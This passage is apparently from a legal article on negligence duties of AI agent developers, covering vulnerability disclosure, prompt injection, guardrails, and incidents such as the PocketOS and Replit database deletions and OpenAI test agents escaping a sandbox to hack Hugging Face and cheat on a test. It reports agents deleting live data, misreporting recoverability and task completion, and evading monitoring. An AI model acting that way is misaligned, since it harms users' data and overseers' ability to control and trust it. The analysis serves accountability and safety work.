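Cursor is a coding tool with AI agents, and its maker says more than 50,000 businesses use it. On 15 December 2025, the security firm Mindgard reported that on Windows, just opening a folder of downloaded code could make Cursor run a malicious program in that folder. The flaw was in Cursor's ordinary software and could be exploited without any error by an AI model.

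Mindgard waited a month for a substantive reply, according to The Hacker News (2026). The company that runs Cursor's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, closed the report as out of scope, reopened it when Mindgard objected, and reproduced the fault. Mindgard then asked for updates in February, March and April but received none. It published the details on 14 July 2026. Three days later an official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), rated the flaw high severity.

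In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor admitted that it had been slow to reply but defended its decision. Under its "shared responsibility model", customers decide which code, tools and outside content to bring in. Cursor also pointed to a security setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. In August it announced a change that stopped the malicious program from running.

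Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that customers can share responsibility only for choices they can see, and that developers open unfamiliar code to inspect it, not to run it. Cursor's security setting was off by default, and turning it on disabled the agent features in untrusted folders. Mindgard also distinguishes the rules of a bounty programme from the safety of customers. This distinction is important in a negligence case because a company may decide which reports it pays for but cannot use that decision to define its own duty of care.

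Cursor would struggle to show that the repair was impractical. Makers of other developer tools had fixed the same type of flaw as early as 2020, and Cursor itself fixed a flaw that another researcher had found in February 2026. If the repair was inexpensive, then by the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, its competitors' delay would not excuse Cursor. As of June, GitHub, Google and OpenAI had received similar reports about their own coding tools, and none had shipped a fix.

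### The duty to warn after a sale

In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors discovered that the brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair cars that came in for service but did not tell the owners. One owner's brakes failed, and he took the car to a garage. A mechanic there forgot about the brakes and drove into a colleague, Comstock. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the company should have warned owners when it learned of the defect, and that the mechanic's mistake did not excuse the company.

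Many US states now recognise a duty to warn after a sale, but not all do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can assume that they are unaware of the risk.
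- The seller can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

An agent developer with a list of paying customers will usually meet the middle two conditions easily. The duty usually requires only a warning, not a recall or an upgrade, and in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995) the Michigan Supreme Court refused to extend *Comstock* to a duty to repair or recall. The duty also comes from product law, which may not cover software. A plaintiff can often avoid both problems if the developer runs the agent on its own servers, because the developer is still providing the service and ordinary negligence applies to its decision to keep running an agent it knows is unsafe.

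Timing a warning is difficult because the warning can also help attackers. A developer can reasonably keep the details of a vulnerability private while it works on a repair and still tell customers which permission to switch off. In the purchasing agent's case, "confirm all new bank details by telephone until further notice" would protect customers without revealing much to a forger. A general statement that AI can make mistakes would not be enough.

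Customers need to hear about repairs too. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a Cursor customer said its security team had stopped using the product after Mindgard's disclosure. Press reports quoted Cursor as saying the flaw was fixed, but the customer could find no statement from Cursor naming the safe version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about the flaws. Silence may do little damage if a company repairs everything on its own servers before anyone is harmed. It is much riskier if customers have to install an update, because they may not know they need it.

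### Prompt injection, a known weakness without a complete repair

EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack, which hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys the attacker. Such attacks work because a language model receives its user's instructions and an outsider's email as the same kind of text, and has no fully reliable way to follow the first and treat the second only as information. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

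*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking one malicious prompt gives users a false sense of security, because another will surface, often on the same day. A developer that blocked only the wording in a customer's report would therefore have a poor defence when a slightly different email worked in June.

Models have become much harder to deceive. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent for robustness against indirect injection, where the instructions come from outside content, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If every attempt had an independent 2.87 percent chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 24 attempts:

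1 − 0.9713^24 ≈ 0.50.

The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be about 95 percent, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and some attackers are much better than others. But it shows why a score that sounds excellent may not be enough for an agent that controls a bank account.

Companies can no longer call indirect prompt injection attacks unforeseeable. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to aim them at agents. But negligence law does not require companies to withdraw every product with a weakness that nobody can remove. An agent developer can assume that some injections will succeed and limit what an attacker would gain, just as a bank that cannot make robbery impossible can limit the cash in each till.

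Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, warns that attackers can steal data from an agent that has a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A company may reasonably deploy an agent that summarises public web pages and has no access to private data, even if attackers can easily mislead the agent. But an agent that reads outside email alongside confidential files needs tight control over where it can send information.

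The purchasing agent could lose money as well as data, so its developer should also restrict its actions. The developer could let the agent take only an invoice number and an amount from each email, and pay only accounts already on file against a matching order. A successful injection might then get a real supplier paid too early, but it could not send $80,000 to a stranger. Deploying the agent with those limits would probably be reasonable, because the developer would no longer be relying on the model to detect every attack, knowing that it sometimes will not.

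Some vendors decline to treat such combinations as flaws. The security firm LayerX showed that hidden instructions in a calendar event could make Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic's add-ons for connecting Claude to other software, run an attacker's code on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum severity score. Anthropic took no action and said that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model is a company's list of the attacks it plans to defend against, so it cannot determine what reasonable care requires. Anthropic's defence would be stronger if users had clearly understood that connecting a calendar and a code-running tool exposed them to this risk.

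### The EU's reporting deadlines

US negligence law sets no fixed deadline for responding to a known vulnerability. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does, at least for reporting. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 as scheduled, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its reporting website the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

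| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

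The Act applies to makers of software and hardware sold in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers a product's supporting online services, but an agent that exists only as a website may fall outside it. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. Because the Act refers to a "mitigating measure", an interim limit can start the 14-day period for a prompt injection vulnerability even if the vulnerability is never completely fixed.

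These deadlines are for reporting, not repair, and the ones for vulnerabilities apply only once an attacker is exploiting the flaw. They would not have applied to EchoLeak, because Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. But a report would give a later plaintiff a reliable date on which the company knew of the flaw. Under the Act (EUR-Lex), the "mere act of notification" does not increase a company's liability. This does not protect a company that reports a flaw and then does nothing for a month, and it does not bind a US court.

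### Can a plaintiff use a later repair as evidence?

In a US federal court, a customer whom an attacker harmed in March could not use Cursor's August 2026 repair to prove that the company could have acted in January. The repair looks like good evidence of that, but the rule on later improvements discussed above would exclude it. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, the federal text published by Justia, also bars using such evidence to prove a defect or the need for a warning.

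If Cursor told the jury that no practical repair existed, the customer could still introduce the August update as evidence to contradict that claim. Defendants therefore often concede that a repair was feasible and argue only that it was not yet reasonable to expect one.

When one flaw harms several customers, each can use a repair to prove negligence only if the repair came before its own loss. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a forged invoice for a bakery in April, the developer finishes a repair in May, and the furniture maker loses its $80,000 in June because nobody sent it the update. The furniture maker can use the May repair, but the bakery cannot, because its loss came first. According to a committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the rule excludes only measures taken after the event that caused the injury. The March report is not a repair, so both customers can use it.

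Agent developers release updates constantly, often without knowing that anyone has suffered a loss. In *Who Knew?*, Boyko and Vacca examine whether the rule excluding evidence of later repairs should apply when the defendant did not know of the injury. The Arizona Supreme Court held in 2010 that Arizona's version does, partly because defendants might also hold back improvements for fear of claims from people they do not know about. Warnings may get less protection than repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a buyer is admissible to prove the defect. This might tempt a developer with Texan customers to word its warnings vaguely, but a vague warning could itself lead to a claim.

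### Does liability discourage companies from looking for flaws?

Rule 407 does not cover the record of how a company found a flaw, so reports from outsiders raise the same worry as test records. A company might decide it is safer not to invite such reports, or to define its bounty programme so narrowly that few qualify. That would be a loss, because outsiders found both EchoLeak and the Cursor flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that finding and fixing AI vulnerabilities depends on vendors receiving and rewarding such reports.

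Companies are most tempted to avoid learning about flaws under rules that depend on actual knowledge. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty depends on what a manufacturer knows and does not require it to search its old products for flaws. A manufacturer that never looks may have nothing to report. Negligence law rewards ignorance less, as it does when a company skips tests. Refusing reports also does not keep a flaw secret, since a researcher can publish it, as Mindgard did, and a criminal can use it without telling anyone.

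Courts can reduce the remaining temptation to avoid vulnerability reports by treating a working channel for them as part of reasonable care, and by judging a company on how it handled the reports it received. A developer that received 200 reports, promptly fixed the dangerous vulnerabilities and recorded why the others could wait should be in a better position than a competitor that received none because it had no reporting channel.

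## When are an agent's guardrails sufficient?

Even if a company tests its agent thoroughly and repairs every flaw that outsiders report, the agent will still sometimes do the wrong thing, and how much harm follows depends on its guardrails. The furniture maker could have told its agent never to pay a new account without asking the clerk. It could also have told its bank to refuse payments to any account missing from an approved list. The bank would then refuse those payments even if the model ignored its instructions.

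### What different guardrails depend on

| Guardrail | What it depends on | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training and written instructions | The model's compliance | The model ignores the rule, loses track of it or obeys an attacker instead |
| Permissions and spending limits | Correct settings | The limits are too broad, or leave another route open |
| Approval steps | A person who reads and understands the request | The person clicks "yes" out of habit |
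| Automated review of each action | A second model or program | It misses some dangerous actions |
| Separate backups and undo functions | Copies that the agent cannot reach | They cannot take back a leaked password |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Somebody noticing in time | The harm is over in seconds |

A technical control may not stop the harm it appears to address. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Guardrail failures contributed to 147 of them. In 77, the restrictions covered the agent's built-in tools but not the command line, which could do the same things. Command filters often failed too, because a filter that blocks the usual delete command will miss a short program that deletes the same file. A court should therefore ask whether a control prevents the result or only one way of reaching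 it. The bank's list prevents the result, because no payment can reach a stranger's account by any route.

Monitoring is of little use against fast harm. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that another coding agent deleted roughly 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. No employee could have stepped in in time. Monitoring works better when harm builds up gradually, such as through a week of odd payments, or when another guardrail delays the damage long enough for someone to notice.

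Backups work only if the agent cannot delete them too. In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after William Baude, a law professor, asked it to renumber some pages. Cross reports that Baude recovered his files only because Dropbox kept old versions that Claude could not reach.

### Why a written rule is weak evidence of care

Suppose a company instructs its agent to "never delete a live database", but the agent has a password that lets it delete one. If the agent does so, the company will cite the instruction as proof that it took care. But the instruction also proves that the company foresaw this kind of harm, and the plaintiff will ask why the company let the agent have the password.

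Employers can often reasonably rely on written rules because employees risk dismissal for breaking them and usually remember them. A company cannot safely assume either about an agent. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model did not follow its user's instructions. In 28 of them, the instruction was no longer in the model's working text, which the software condenses during long sessions. A better model would not solve that problem, because it would not have the instruction either. These reports are public complaints, so they cannot show how often models disobey, but they show that disobedience is a known type of failure.

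*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents with real tools and few enforced limits. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine, with email, a chat service, stored files and unrestricted access to the command line. The researchers documented eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

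The study also describes attacks that the agents resisted, including a request to help forge emails. It was designed to find failures, so it gives no failure rates, and newer models may do better. In court, it would serve mainly as another published warning to companies that give an agent a command line and rely on written instructions to contain it.

Written rules are still useful because some standards, such as "be polite to suppliers", are hard to enforce in any other way, and because a rule that a model follows 99 times in 100 prevents much harm. A rule is weak evidence of sufficient guardrails mainly where the company could easily have removed the agent's ability to break it.

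### PocketOS: nine seconds and four companies

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data from Railway, a cloud host, was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS had created the access token only for adding and removing web domains, and Crane writes that he had no warning that it could also delete live data. The ordinary backups were on the deleted volume, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Its customers, mostly car rental businesses, had people arriving that Saturday to collect cars whose bookings were gone.

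When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This answer, which the media called a confession, is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may produce whatever seems to fit. The rules it listed are better evidence, since anyone can check them against the configuration. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

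Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, disputes some of this. Railway kept separate off-site backups, but the deletion made them look unavailable to the customer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the company restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane, who confirmed this. Crane had complained that tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that Railway's design did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to a project or an environment, so a token for the live system's web domains might still have been able to delete the live data.

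Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when The Deep Dive published *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Nobody has published what the missing guardrails would have cost, so the costs below are rough estimates.

| Guardrail | Who controlled it | Likely cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the token out of files the agent could read | PocketOS | Minutes | Agent could not have sent the command |
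| Tokens limited to one type of action | Railway | Weeks of engineering | Token for web domains could not have deleted data |
| 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect | Railway | Days of engineering | Customer could have undone the deletion |
| Confirmation that an agent cannot give itself | Railway | Moderate, because it would interrupt customers' automatic scripts | Probably would have stopped the deletion |
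| Recent backup with another provider | PocketOS | A small monthly fee | Fast recovery, but no prevention |
| Approval before commands that reach outside systems | Cursor, through its design, and PocketOS, through its settings | Frequent interruptions | Depends on whether the person read the request |
| Training the model to stop and ask | Anthropic | High, with uncertain results | Lower chance of deletion |

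The missing 48-hour delay is the hardest omission to defend. Railway already applied the delay when a person deleted a volume through its website, but not when a program sent the same command. The website's delay existed before the loss and shows that Railway thought the precaution worthwhile and knew how to build it, so a plaintiff would not need to rely on Railway's later repair, which a court might exclude as proof of negligence. Railway could answer that customers' scripts relied on immediate deletion, but it changed the behaviour within days, so the obstacle was probably small. Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI", but he also acknowledged the missing delay, which was Railway's own design choice.

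If one of the car rental businesses sued PocketOS, it could point out that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file its agent could open and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Crane's answer, that he did not know what the token could do, is respectable for a small company but would be much weaker now, after so much publicity. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might destroy live systems. A company that advertises a guardrail invites customers to rely on it, and a plaintiff would want to know why it did not work here.

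### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted the live database of a user, Jason Lemkin. Tom's Hardware reports that this happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had ordered the agent to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he did. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and lost the data permanently, so a company that offers an undo function also has to make sure customers can find it without asking the agent.

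Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible", according to NDTV, and promised Lemkin a refund. Over a weekend Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also worked on its restore function and on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Most of these changes replace an instruction to the agent with a limit on what it can do. If an agent in the development environment has no connection to the live database, it cannot delete live data even if it ignores the code freeze.

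Replit could act so quickly partly because it both made the agent and hosted the database. In the PocketOS case, different companies controlled the agent, the model, the token and the host, and each could reasonably have thought that another would prevent a disaster. But Replit's repair came nine months before PocketOS lost its data, so a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that the industry knew agents could wipe out live databases and that keeping agents away from them was practical.

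### A reasonable safer alternative

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiff normally has to describe the alternative and show that the manufacturer could have built it and that it would have prevented or reduced the injury. The comparison covers the whole product, so a change that removes one danger but creates a worse one does not count as safer.

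California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In some cases, a plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

Even if courts decide that software is not a product, the test is useful in negligence cases because it requires the plaintiff to specify what the company should have built. Mukherjee and Chang compare their review of an AI system's safety architecture to design-defect analysis.

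Suppose the furniture maker argues that the purchasing agent should have had an approval step. Saying "a human should have been involved" is too vague, because some approval steps would not have prevented the loss. If the clerk had seen a box reading "Pay $80,000 to the timber yard?", the clerk would probably have approved, because the furniture maker did owe the timber yard money. A better step would stop only payments to a new account, show the old and new account numbers side by side, and ask the clerk to telephone the supplier. The clerk would then be checking the change of account, which is what made the payment dangerous.

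The developer can reply that customers could have switched on such a step themselves. This is a good reply if the setting was easy to find and the developer explained the danger. If the setting was hidden in a menu, the plaintiff will argue that the safe version should have been the default.

### When is a warning not enough?

A warning is usually cheaper than a redesign, so companies have a reason to prefer it. Under the *Restatement*, a warning does not generally excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed the danger out. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger rim, despite a label with a picture warning of this danger, and was injured when the tyre exploded. The jury could take the label into account, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence of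 a safer design that competitors already used.

The reasoning is that even generally careful people overlook, forget or misjudge warnings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews research showing that few people read or understand the permission screens of ordinary software. It adds that agents pose a distinct difficulty because the information needed to judge an action may not appear in the action itself. "Delete volume 3d2c" looks harmless to someone who does not know that the volume holds the live database.

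Railway's documentation had warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Crane calls the warning "buried", and a customer who found it would still have had to realise that an agent might wipe the volume. A delay on deletions protects customers who never read the documentation. It can also protect people such as the car rental businesses, who were not Railway's customers and would never have seen the warning.

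A warning may be enough when no redesign would remove the danger without ruining the product and the user can act on the warning. For example, a tool for experienced programmers has to be able to delete files. Its developer might reasonably tell users to keep a separate copy of their work, provided the tool cannot access that copy.

### Approval fatigue

An approval step works without the agent's compliance, but it relies on a person's attention, and evidence suggests that people miss most dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6 percent of these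 commands, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

These rates can change the result of the cost-benefit test. In the earlier example of the database agent, requiring approval for every task cost $200,000 a year and prevented nine of ten losses. If reviewers catch only 13.6 percent, the step prevents 1.36 losses, worth $68,000, and is no longer worth its cost. Requiring approval only for deletions cost $20,000 and covered eight of the ten losses. Reviewers who see few requests might catch 17 percent of those eight, which is also 1.36 losses. By asking for approval less often, the company would get the same $68,000 of protection for a tenth of the cost, and the step would still easily pass the test.

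Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a real database. But other research supports the general finding. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. Zhong and colleagues found 80 reports of harm or weakness in which users had let the agent act without asking permission.

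Automated review can miss overreach and leave users with less control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some overreach when the user's request was ambiguous. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the system still missed 7 percent of the attacks that an outside firm, Apollo Research, had designed to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the alternative to constant permission requests was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

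Better design can reduce the number of permission requests while keeping a person involved. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer requests when its agent could act freely inside a sandbox. People also pay more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets the agent work on provisional copies and asks the user to accept all the changes at the end. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other three.

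A developer that knows its customers approve nearly everything can foresee that they will approve a harmful action too, so showing that a person clicked "approve" is not a complete defense. The click still affects that person's share of the fault, especially if the request was clear and such requests were rare.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* proposes turning several of these guardrails into a standard of care for developers, called the Reasonable Agent Standard. It has four requirements:

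- Before a high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and a person confirms it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, or has serious financial or legal consequences.
- When a person may rely on the agent's advice, the interface shows how certain the advice is and where it came from.
- During long tasks, the agent or an outside check periodically verifies that the work still serves the user's goal.
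- The developer or deployer keeps records, protected against tampering, of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions.

One case behind the first requirement came from a *New York Times* report in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Under the standard, it would have had to ask him before agreeing, because arranging meetings does not normally include spending that much money.

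The standard also covers users who choose to let an agent run without asking for approval. An informed and specific choice can increase the user's share of the fault, but it does not give the agent permission for everything. This rule would be harder to apply to a product that runs without constant approvals by default, as Claude Code has done for many customers since August 2026, because someone who never changed a setting has hardly made an informed choice to give up control.

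The advantage for courts is that they could check whether a feature exists without judging the quality of a model's decisions. But a feature such as an approval step can exist and still stop almost nothing. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that users may start confirming out of habit, that displays of uncertainty may overload them, and that repeated checks may encourage them to work around the system. It recommends experiments to test whether these problems occur.

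The definition of high risk is also very broad, because almost every email affects an outsider. If the purchasing agent had to ask before each message to a supplier, the furniture maker would lose much of the benefit of having an agent, and the clerk would soon stop reading the requests. *Acting with AI* replies that the checks should be proportionate to the risk. That is sensible, but it brings back the judgement about reasonableness that a list of features was supposed to make easier. Finally, the standard is for developers of agents, but one of the cheapest missing guardrails in the PocketOS case was the cloud host's to provide.

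### Matching guardrails to the possible harm

Whether guardrails are sufficient depends first on how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a practical way to sort actions by these two qualities. The software blocks the worst actions, allows the harmless ones, and sends the rest to a person. For the purchasing agent, that could mean never letting it raise its own spending limit, always letting it match invoices to orders, and sending new bank accounts to the clerk. Being able to reverse an action can make up for a lack of approval, but not always. Restoring every file does not undo the theft of a password, and Zhong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome involved loss that nobody could fully recover.

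The more an agent can access, the more damage its mistakes can do. An agent that can reach only one test database needs few other guardrails, but the same agent needs many if it has a token for a company's whole account. The easiest improvement is then usually a narrower token. A small deployer can therefore act reasonably with few guardrails if it has kept the agent's access narrow.

A company also needs evidence that its guardrails work. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be empty or, as at PocketOS, three months old. A spending limit may apply to card payments but not to bank transfers. The furniture maker could test its approval step by occasionally adding a forged invoice to the clerk's queue, much as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into its testers' sessions. If the clerk approves the forgery, the company has learned, without losing money, that it needs a different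 guardrail, and it will have to act on that knowledge.

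## How do these standards apply to the Hugging Face intrusion?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had several warnings that the guardrails around a test environment were failing. In July, agents being tested there broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The report is the company's own account, but it describes what staff saw and decided in more detail than most defendants would volunteer, so a negligence claim would probably start with it.

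### What OpenAI knew and decided

The agents were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. An experimental model that OpenAI had built for internal research, and did not intend to release, carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet but let them fetch software packages through a shared internal service that ran another company's software.

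| Date in 2026 | What happened or came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and some forbidden internet access | The report describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were misusing the package service | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
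| 5 July | A second alert led staff to signs of an administrator-level takeover of the service | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | | Rebuilt the service with tighter limits and told the software's maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown intruder | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
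| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They gained administrator-level access there less than 13 hours after first running their own commands, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

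OpenAI's monitoring never detected the intrusion. The alert on 19 July was about separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the connection.

The report concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This does not admit negligence, because a company can often see afterwards that it could have done more. To prove negligence, a plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable company would have done more with what OpenAI knew at the time.

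### Did OpenAI owe Hugging Face a duty of care?

The harm came from a test, and no customer was using the agents. Product liability is therefore a poor fit, because it generally covers things that a company sells or distributes. Negligence covers conduct of any kind, including research. For example, a carmaker that tests experimental brakes on a public road owes a duty to other drivers even if it never sells the car.

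The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI says that only a small number of its own staff used the model. A plaintiff who repeated the Pennsylvania version would be making a claim that OpenAI could easily disprove. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty over careless releases would also need to cover agents that escape before release.

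Hugging Face has a good argument that it was among those OpenAI's tests put at risk, because anyone testing hacking agents can foresee that an escaped agent might hack somebody. The type of loss is a harder issue. If Hugging Face's only loss was the money it spent investigating the attack and replacing its passwords, OpenAI would argue that negligence law does not cover purely financial loss. Hugging Face could reply that the agents damaged its property by changing its systems, including a private code repository. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so a contract between them might affect the claim.

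### Was it reasonable to test without the usual safeguards?

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and without the standing instructions and automatic review of actions that it uses in its products. It had a serious reason to leave out the filters, because a developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on will not learn what the model could do for someone who got around them. Companies also need to know what a model can do before choosing safeguards for its release, so a court should be slow to call testing without filters careless in itself.

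But the same reason called for stronger isolation. With the model's own safeguards off, containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox, and many agents shared one package service that could communicate with the outside world. OpenAI says the design balanced security and usefulness as it understood the threat then, since some work needed software packages or web pages. That argument is fair for ordinary research but weaker for a test of hacking skills, where OpenAI could have loaded the packages in advance and cut the connection. A plaintiff would still need an expert to say what this would have cost and whether the test would have worked.

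Monitoring the agents without blocking them would also have left them free to show what they could do. OpenAI already used monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly for its employees' use of coding agents, and it had not extended them in the same way to research tests. As with Railway's delay on deletions, the defendant already used the precaution elsewhere and would have trouble arguing that it was impractical. OpenAI could reply that it ran research on a far larger scale and that checking all that reasoning would have been expensive.

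An easier precaution would have been to screen the test for tasks that might be impossible. The test's creators had said that some might be, and OpenAI found afterwards that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages. The agents had looked for ways to cheat when they could not find honest answers. OpenAI had studied such cheating for a decade, so it could foresee that some agents would try it.

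Removing all 198 tasks would have made the test less useful, because it needs hard questions to show when a new model improves. But OpenAI could have stopped each agent after a set amount of effort. The chance that an agent joined the unauthorised messaging rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it, and some agents were allowed far more than OpenAI's customers can use. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability, so a lower limit would have made the result less informative. A limit that applied only after an agent had stopped making progress would have affected the result less.

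### Was OpenAI's response to the warnings adequate?

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue is difficult to defend. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who ignored 97 emails, OpenAI's responders had read the alert, investigated it and linked it to agents using the package service to communicate and move around the network. OpenAI can answer that suspicious network traffic is normal in a hacking test, and that on that day responders had evidence of activity inside its own network, not of an attack on anybody else.

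That answer no longer holds from 5 July, when staff found signs that someone had taken control of the service. OpenAI's immediate response was much better. It took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. After the rebuild, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so the repair had some effect.

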